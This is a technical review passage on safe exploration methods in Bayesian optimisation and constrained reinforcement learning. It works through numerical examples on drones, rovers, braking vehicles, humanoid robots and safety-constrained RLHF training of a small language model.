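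The noise is easier to estimate, because engineers can repeat the same safe test. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses samples of the noise to bound its size with high probability, without assuming that the noise is Gaussian or equally strong everywhere. The basic idea is to treat the largest error in a sample as a likely limit. If the noise at a setting does not change over time, 300 independent samples give about 95% confidence that no more than 1% of later errors will exceed the largest one in the sample. These samples do not measure how quickly the function changes between settings, so the learner still needs a norm bound or a limit on slope to move away from the seed.

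### Becoming more cautious after each violation

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no assumptions about the function. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of a model's predicted ranges according to how often they have been wrong. The algorithm needs a safe seed and feedback on whether each trial was safe, but it guarantees only that violations make up at most a chosen fraction of the run.

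A simplified version for a tolerance of 10% works as follows:

1. Start with ranges of two standard deviations on either side.
2. After a violation, widen them by 0.9 standard deviations.
3. After a safe trial, narrow them by 0.1, but never below zero.
4. Whenever the width is 5 or more, test only the safe seed.

Suppose V of the first T trials are violations. The width is at least 2 + 0.9V − 0.1(T − V), which equals 2 + V − 0.1T. The width cannot exceed 5.9, because the learner returns to the seed once the width reaches 5. So V is at most 0.1T + 3.9. This proof does not use the kernel, the norm or the slope, so the limit holds even if the Gaussian process is useless. A poor model would make the learner return to the seed more often.

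The width behaves much like the penalty on violation in online optimisation, and the guarantee has the same weakness. This simplified learner could have 6 violations in 30 trials (20%) and 103 in 1,000 (about 10%). The published method chooses its internal target so that the whole run stays within the tolerance, but a 10% tolerance would still allow three crashes in 30 flights.

Without any assumption about the function, a learner can be sure of avoiding every violation only by staying at the seed, even if the designer sets the tolerance low enough to allow less than one violation in the planned run. The conformal method is useful when the machine can survive occasional failures and engineers would rather limit how many occur than rely on a model they cannot check.

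### What clean runs on hardware can establish

Defenders of fixed widths can point to the successful applications of SafeOpt and its variants listed by Stenger and colleagues, which include quadrotors, a rotating drive system, a pendulum and a walking robot. Fiedler and colleagues accept that rules of thumb can work well in practice. An algorithm can be safe even if its proof is invalid, since the proof may require far more caution than the machine needs. Cautious kernel settings can also make up for narrow ranges. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* notes that its settings for the more sophisticated controller turned out to be conservative for the real drone.

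This record is good evidence that the method can tune real controllers in few trials without constant crashes, but much weaker evidence that the risk is low enough for an expensive or dangerous machine. Like the stimulation trials, the 30 flights by Berkenkamp and colleagues were not independent. Even 30 independent flights without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per flight was below about 10%.

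Published successes may also leave out earlier crashes that taught researchers which settings to use. Fiedler and colleagues argue that if engineers find a suitable width by trial and error, the method as a whole no longer avoids every violation. If any crash could destroy the machine, engineers have to choose the width correctly before the first trial.

A width that worked on one machine may also fail on another, because the standard deviation depends on the model used to calculate it. Two standard deviations under a kernel that assumes rapid change can be much more cautious than three under a kernel that assumes slow change. Studies that report only the width and the number of violations therefore give engineers little basis for choosing settings for a new robot. They would be more useful if they also reported how the researchers chose the kernel, how many runs they made beforehand, and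 how close the trials came to the limit.

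## Robots that learn a whole policy: actions with delayed consequences

In the drone experiments, each flight tested one pair of gains, and the next flight started afresh. A robot that learns a whole policy chooses an action many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that improves such policies by trial and error.

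Researchers call the situation the state. For a vehicle, it might be the position and speed. Each step corresponds to a round in the earlier sections. The policy picks an action, the learner receives a reward and a cost, and the state changes. After a fixed number of steps, the episode ends and the learner starts again. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner usually does not know these probabilities.

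A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on cost. In its standard form, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode among those that satisfy

expected total cost per episode ≤ d.

Many papers also discount later rewards and costs, giving them less weight. Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because it is simple. Because total cost has the same structure as total reward, a method can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. In primal-dual methods, this multiple sets the penalty for violation.

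### Seven ways to state the limit

Wachi and colleagues survey seven common formulations of safety constraints, and a policy can satisfy some of them while violating others. Suppose a warehouse robot makes trips of 100 steps, and each step in which it scrapes a shelf has a cost of 1. Policy A scrapes a shelf once on every trip, at step 50. Policy B scrapes a shelf on only one trip in ten, but on that trip it does so at all ten steps from 41 to 50. Both policies have an expected total cost of 1 per trip.

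| What the limit applies to | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Expected number of steps in unsafe states | 1 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Probability of entering any unsafe state during a trip | 10% | Breaks it (100%) | Meets it (10%) |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.1 | Breaks it (1 at step 50) | Meets it (at most 0.1) |
| Total cost, with certainty | 1 | Meets it | Breaks it (10 on some trips) |
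| Cost at each step, with certainty | 0 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The seventh formulation is like the last row, except that the limit can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. It can also express a limit on total cost by setting each step's limit to whatever remains of the total. If the total is 1, a single scrape reduces the limit to 0 for the rest of the trip. This works because costs are never negative, so careful steps cannot raise the limit again.

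Wachi and colleagues note that the formulations requiring certainty usually lead to lower rewards. They recommend choosing a formulation based on how much safety the application needs.

### Safe after training or safe throughout

The formulations don't specify when a policy must satisfy its limit. Some methods guarantee the limit only after training has converged, and others also guarantee it during training. Wachi and colleagues list well over a dozen methods that learn by interacting with their environment under a limit on expected total cost, but mark only one, DOPE, as guaranteed safe during training. Nearly all the methods they list for limits that must hold with certainty at every step have this guarantee.

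As in online optimisation, a method that raises the penalty for violating the limit only after it observes violations has to run unsafe policies first. In a training run of 1,000 episodes, a guarantee about the last policy could hold even if the first 999 all broke the limit. Some guarantees cover only an average over the training policies, so cautious policies can offset unsafe ones.

Violations during training cause no physical harm if the learner trains in a simulator or on stored data. Wachi and colleagues recommend this when the simulator is accurate or there is enough data. Otherwise the learner has to improve its policy on the real machine, where violations can cause harm.

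Even a guarantee for every training episode may allow a lot of harm if it limits only the expected violation. Policy B could satisfy such a guarantee in all 1,000 episodes while scraping shelves in about 100 of them.

### When the violation comes after the mistake

A vehicle travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 m/s, it needs 10 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 12.5 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the vehicle is 11 m from a wall at that speed and the learner knows only that the braking rate is between 4 and 5 m/s², the learner cannot be sure that braking immediately will prevent a collision.

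The vehicle has not broken any limit, since it is not touching the wall. If its braking rate is 5 m/s², it can stop with a metre to spare. If the rate is 4 m/s², it will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s, roughly 1.6 seconds after it starts to brake, and nothing it does in that time can prevent the crash. It should have started braking at least 12.5 m from the wall, so a cost that the learner receives only on impact comes too late for it to avoid the crash.

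A learner therefore has to check that an action is within the limit now and that it leaves a safe continuation. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

- Every state in the zone satisfies the constraint.
- Every next state that the learner considers plausible also has an action in the zone.

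Once inside the zone, the learner can therefore always choose an action that keeps it there. Yang and colleagues also count the fewest steps to a violation if every transition goes as badly as the model allows. This number is infinite inside the zone but finite for the vehicle 11 m from the wall, although the vehicle may in fact be able to stop.

With braking rates between 4 and 5 m/s² still plausible, the vehicle is certain to stop within 11 m only if its speed is at most √(2 × 4 × 11), or about 9.4 m/s. A known rate of 5 m/s² would allow up to 10.5 m/s. Testing the brakes at low speed would show the rate at that speed. From 5 m/s, the vehicle stops in 2.5 m at the higher rate and 3.1 m at the lower one, so the test is safe anywhere more than 3.1 m from the wall. The result helps at 10 m/s only if the braking rate is the same at both speeds, or if there is a known limit on how much it can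 differ.

So the learner needs prior knowledge here too. Yang and colleagues say that safe exploration is almost impossible without a prior model of the environment. They also prove that the largest feasible zone under a model cannot grow unless data from inside the zone reduce uncertainty about what happens outside it. In the braking example, the low-speed test provides such data.

### Keeping a known way back

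Many reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, but a rover that slides into a crater may never get out. As Wachi and colleagues recount, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel dropped this assumption in 2012 and required the learner to keep a way back to its initial safe state. In 2016 Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause extended SafeOpt's Gaussian-process approach to problems with states and applied it to simulated Mars exploration. Their method is meant to ensure that the rover visits only safe states while it learns.

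SafeOpt can test any setting it has certified, whatever it tested before. A rover can move only to neighbouring locations, so it also needs a safe route there and back. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, add a location to the safe set only if it passes three tests:

1. Measurements and a known limit on how fast safety changes with distance show that the location is safe.
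2. The rover can reach it in one move from the existing safe set.
3. The rover can return to the existing safe set through locations that pass the first test.

For the third test, the algorithm works backwards from the old safe set. It first finds the locations from which the robot can return to that set in one move, then the locations from which it can reach those in one move, and so on until it finds no more. A flat patch of ground fails this test if every way out is too steep, even though the patch itself is safe.

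Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every state the rover visits under their algorithm is safe, both during and after exploration. They tested the algorithm in simulation on a 40 × 40-cell map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The algorithm had no violations, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes had one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method, because the new algorithm estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements.

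They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the earlier method. The 1,979 states cannot be individual cells, because the map has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The states may be pairs of a cell and a move.

Their guarantee assumes that the rover can predict exactly where each move will take it, and that only the slopes and rewards are unknown. But in the braking example, the learner cannot predict what an action will do, so it cannot simply compute a route back.

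*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) deals with dead ends by assuming that the learner has an emergency stop. Its method, MASE, estimates how much each action counts toward the safety limit and adds a margin for error. If this total exceeds the limit for every action in the next state, the learner stops and returns to the start. With high probability, this keeps every step of training within the limit.

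MASE also penalises the action that led to the dead end, so that the learner avoids it in later episodes. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin for error among the available actions. With a constant of 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and a margin of 0.05 gives a penalty of 20. The penalty is smaller when the margin is wide because the learner may have stopped only because it had too little information. In simulated tasks, MASE violated no constraints, even during training.

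The emergency stop has to work from every state. A person can pick up a slow robot and carry it back to the start, but no emergency stop works for a vehicle that is 11 m from a wall and needs 12.5 m to brake.

### Switching to a backup policy in time

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the emergency stop with a backup policy, a cautious policy that engineers obtain from a simulator or from stored data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner follow a new policy until the backup has to take over. At each step, it makes the following calculation:

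1. Add up the cost of the episode so far.
2. Predict the cost of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy from then on, with an allowance for uncertainty about the environment.
3. If the two amounts together are below the budget, take the proposed action. Otherwise, follow the backup.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 4. If the predicted further cost is 5, the learner can continue. If it is 7, the total would be 11, so the backup takes over. In the braking example, the backup might be to brake as hard as possible. If a braking rate of 4 is still plausible, the prediction has to be cautious enough to trigger the backup 12.5 m from the wall.

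The learner tries riskier policies in a model of the environment learned from data. Each simulated run ends as soon as the backup would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there. A new policy therefore does well only if it earns more than the backup without triggering it. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. As the model improves, the allowance for uncertainty shrinks and the backup takes over less often.

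Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within the budget during learning. As with policy B, the actual cost of an individual episode can still be far higher. The theorem does not require every state to be safe either, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states for future work.

The proof assumes that the backup is safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and that its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. It also assumes a known bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics, the same kind of number that engineers could not derive when tuning controllers. The experiments replace the model in the proof with groups of neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, so they test the idea more than the theorem.

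SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks, where engineers' backup policies came from a version of the environment with different dynamics. Wendl and colleagues generally judged this by the average cost over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit.

They also trained a small remote-controlled race car that chose its actions 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the backup's reward, and the reported average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

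*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, a learner that knows a policy that meets the limits with room to spare can, with high probability, meet them with every policy it runs. This is true even if it has to estimate the known policy's costs first. Without such a policy, the learner has to search for one, and Li and colleagues can guarantee only that total violation stays below a constant. They also allow limits at single steps, but only on expected cost.

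### Planning against every plausible model

A learner without a good backup policy can look for actions that are safe under every model it has not ruled out. Yang and colleagues' algorithm does this by alternating between two steps. It computes the largest feasible zone under the remaining models, then uses data from inside that zone to rule out predictions that conflict with the measurements or would require the environment to change too abruptly between neighbouring states and actions. A smaller set of models gives a larger zone, which provides more data.

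The process ends when neither the zone nor the set of models changes, a state Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone may be smaller than the true one, because data from inside it may not be enough to determine what happens beyond its edge. As with SafeOpt, the learner will probably not find a safe region separate from the one it starts in.

The guarantee covers every state, during learning and over an unlimited future. It involves no failure probability, because the environment is deterministic and the true dynamics must be among the plausible models from the start. Identifying every impossible prediction exactly is too hard to compute, so the practical version rules out only some of them, which makes it more cautious. Yang and colleagues report no violations on classic control tasks, which are small standard test problems.

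For more complicated robots, checking every plausible model takes too much computation. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a finite sample instead. Before each episode, their algorithm, SBSRL, looks for a policy that keeps the expected total cost within a slightly tightened limit under every sampled model and, among such policies, has the highest predicted reward. In the braking example, a plan based only on the average rate of 4.5 would start to brake 11.1 m from the wall, and the vehicle would crash if the true rate were 4. If the sample includes a model with a rate close to 4, the learner has to brake earlier.

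SBSRL also requires each policy to visit states where the model is uncertain enough. If the highest-reward policy already does so, the learner does not have to explore further. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this requirement. The final policy is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach from its initial safe policies by a continuous path of safe policies.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the limit for every episode during learning and for the final policy. The theorem holds only if at least one sampled model is very close to the truth everywhere. Suppose the state has four variables, an episode has 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit must then be tightened by more than 1 unless some sampled model predicts every variable to within 0.000005.

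For a 95% chance of having such a sample, the theorem's formula then requires at least 8,900 models if the norm bound is 2, and about 200 million if it is 3. Both figures leave out a term that increases them further as the required accuracy rises. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but found that far fewer models were enough in practice.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every training episode over five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model instead of the sample exceeded the limit on both tasks.

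They also tested SBSRL on a race car controlled at 60 Hz, again with neural networks in place of the model in the proof. The initial policy came from stored driving data. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, so a positive limit on the expected cost would allow some collisions. Over three repetitions, the car earned more reward than with the initial policy and kept its cost within the limit. Checking only the average prediction led to higher costs during training.

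### Limiting the chance of leaving the safe states

For a walking robot, the probability of a fall may matter more than the expected time it spends on the ground. Mestres and colleagues developed a method that can limit the probability that a robot leaves a set of safe states at any time during an episode. At each update, the method estimates the policy change that would most improve performance, then looks for the closest change that uses at most a fixed fraction of the remaining safety margin. If the first policy is unsafe and the fraction is 10%, each update reduces the violation by at least 10%.

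These statements would be exact if the learner could measure the probability and its slope perfectly. With estimates, the method has only the guarantee from the first section that violation stays below a stated amount with high probability throughout training. Part of that amount shrinks as the learner runs more episodes per update. The rest comes from systematic bias in the estimates, which Mestres and colleagues do not know precisely.

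The theorem also requires more episodes as the number of policy parameters grows. Suppose a neural network has 100,000 parameters, each component of the estimated slopes is at most 1, the tolerated sampling error is 0.1, and the allowed failure probability is 0.1% per update. The formula then requires about 400 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the requirement.

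The experiments did not limit the probability directly either, because learning tended to stall when the only signal was whether the whole episode had been safe. The researchers instead limited a cumulative cost based on the number of unsafe steps. By the inequality from the first section, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below 0.05 guarantees at most a 5% chance of entering an unsafe state, but this limit can be much stricter than necessary when violations cluster.

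Discounting weakens this guarantee because late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting improved practical performance, and they calculated its effect on the probability. For an episode of 500 steps, the length of their humanoid episodes, a discount of 0.1% per step raises the guaranteed maximum from 5% to about 6.5%. With a discount of 1% per step, the formula gives a maximum of 150%, so it no longer limits the probability.

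They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. When walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, limit its tilt and stay balanced over its feet. When crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 m. The drone had to avoid obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

In simulation, the method led to far fewer unsafe episodes than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a constraint. On a squatting task, the standard algorithm did about as well when the researchers added a suitable penalty for unsafe behaviour, but they could not tell beforehand how large the penalty should be.

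All training took place in simulation, and the real robots ran only finished policies. The hardware tests therefore provide evidence about safety after learning and show that policies can transfer from a simulator to a real robot. They do not show that either robot could have learned safely in the real world.

### Learning from human judgments

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on human feedback. The state is the prompt and the conversation so far, and the action is the model's response. People judge which responses are more helpful or harmless, and training changes the policy accordingly. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every policy used during training to meet a minimum expected harmlessness score. They argue that people may inspect or even deploy these intermediate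 policies, so it is not enough for the final one to be safe.

Their algorithm starts from a policy that is known to meet the limit with room to spare. Each update has four steps:

1. Ask people whether the current policy's responses are harmless enough, and use their answers to calculate a cautious estimate of the safety margin.
2. Run slightly altered copies of the policy, and ask people to compare their responses with those of the original.
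3. Use the comparisons to find a change that makes the policy more helpful, with a push away from the safety limit that grows as the margin shrinks.
4. Make the change small enough to use up at most half of the estimated margin.

For example, if the estimated margin is 0.4, one update can reduce the margin by at most 0.2. The altered copies in the second step must also be safe, because people see their responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all these policies meet the limit throughout training.

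They compared the algorithm with a primal-dual method, first on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three safety constraints. Over 2,000 updates, the new algorithm's policies never violated a constraint, while the primal-dual method's policies did so 66.6% of the time with low noise and 68.9% with high noise.

For the second experiment, the researchers added eight parameters to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained them for 300 updates. They simulated human judgments using scores from two other models.

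| | New algorithm | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies below the harmlessness limit | None | 43.5% |
| Lowest estimated safety margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness, from a starting score of 2.39 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The primal-dual policies that met the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still above the new algorithm's final score. This means the primal-dual method's higher helpfulness does not come only from its unsafe policies, and that the new algorithm's caution also slowed its progress within the safe region.

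The guarantee covers the expected score over prompts and responses, so a policy can meet it and still give some very harmful answers. With the batch sizes in the language-model experiment, a full run of 300 updates uses about 157 million simulated judgments to train only eight parameters. Based on the main term in the theorem, halving the permitted gap to the best safe policy takes 256 times as many judgments.
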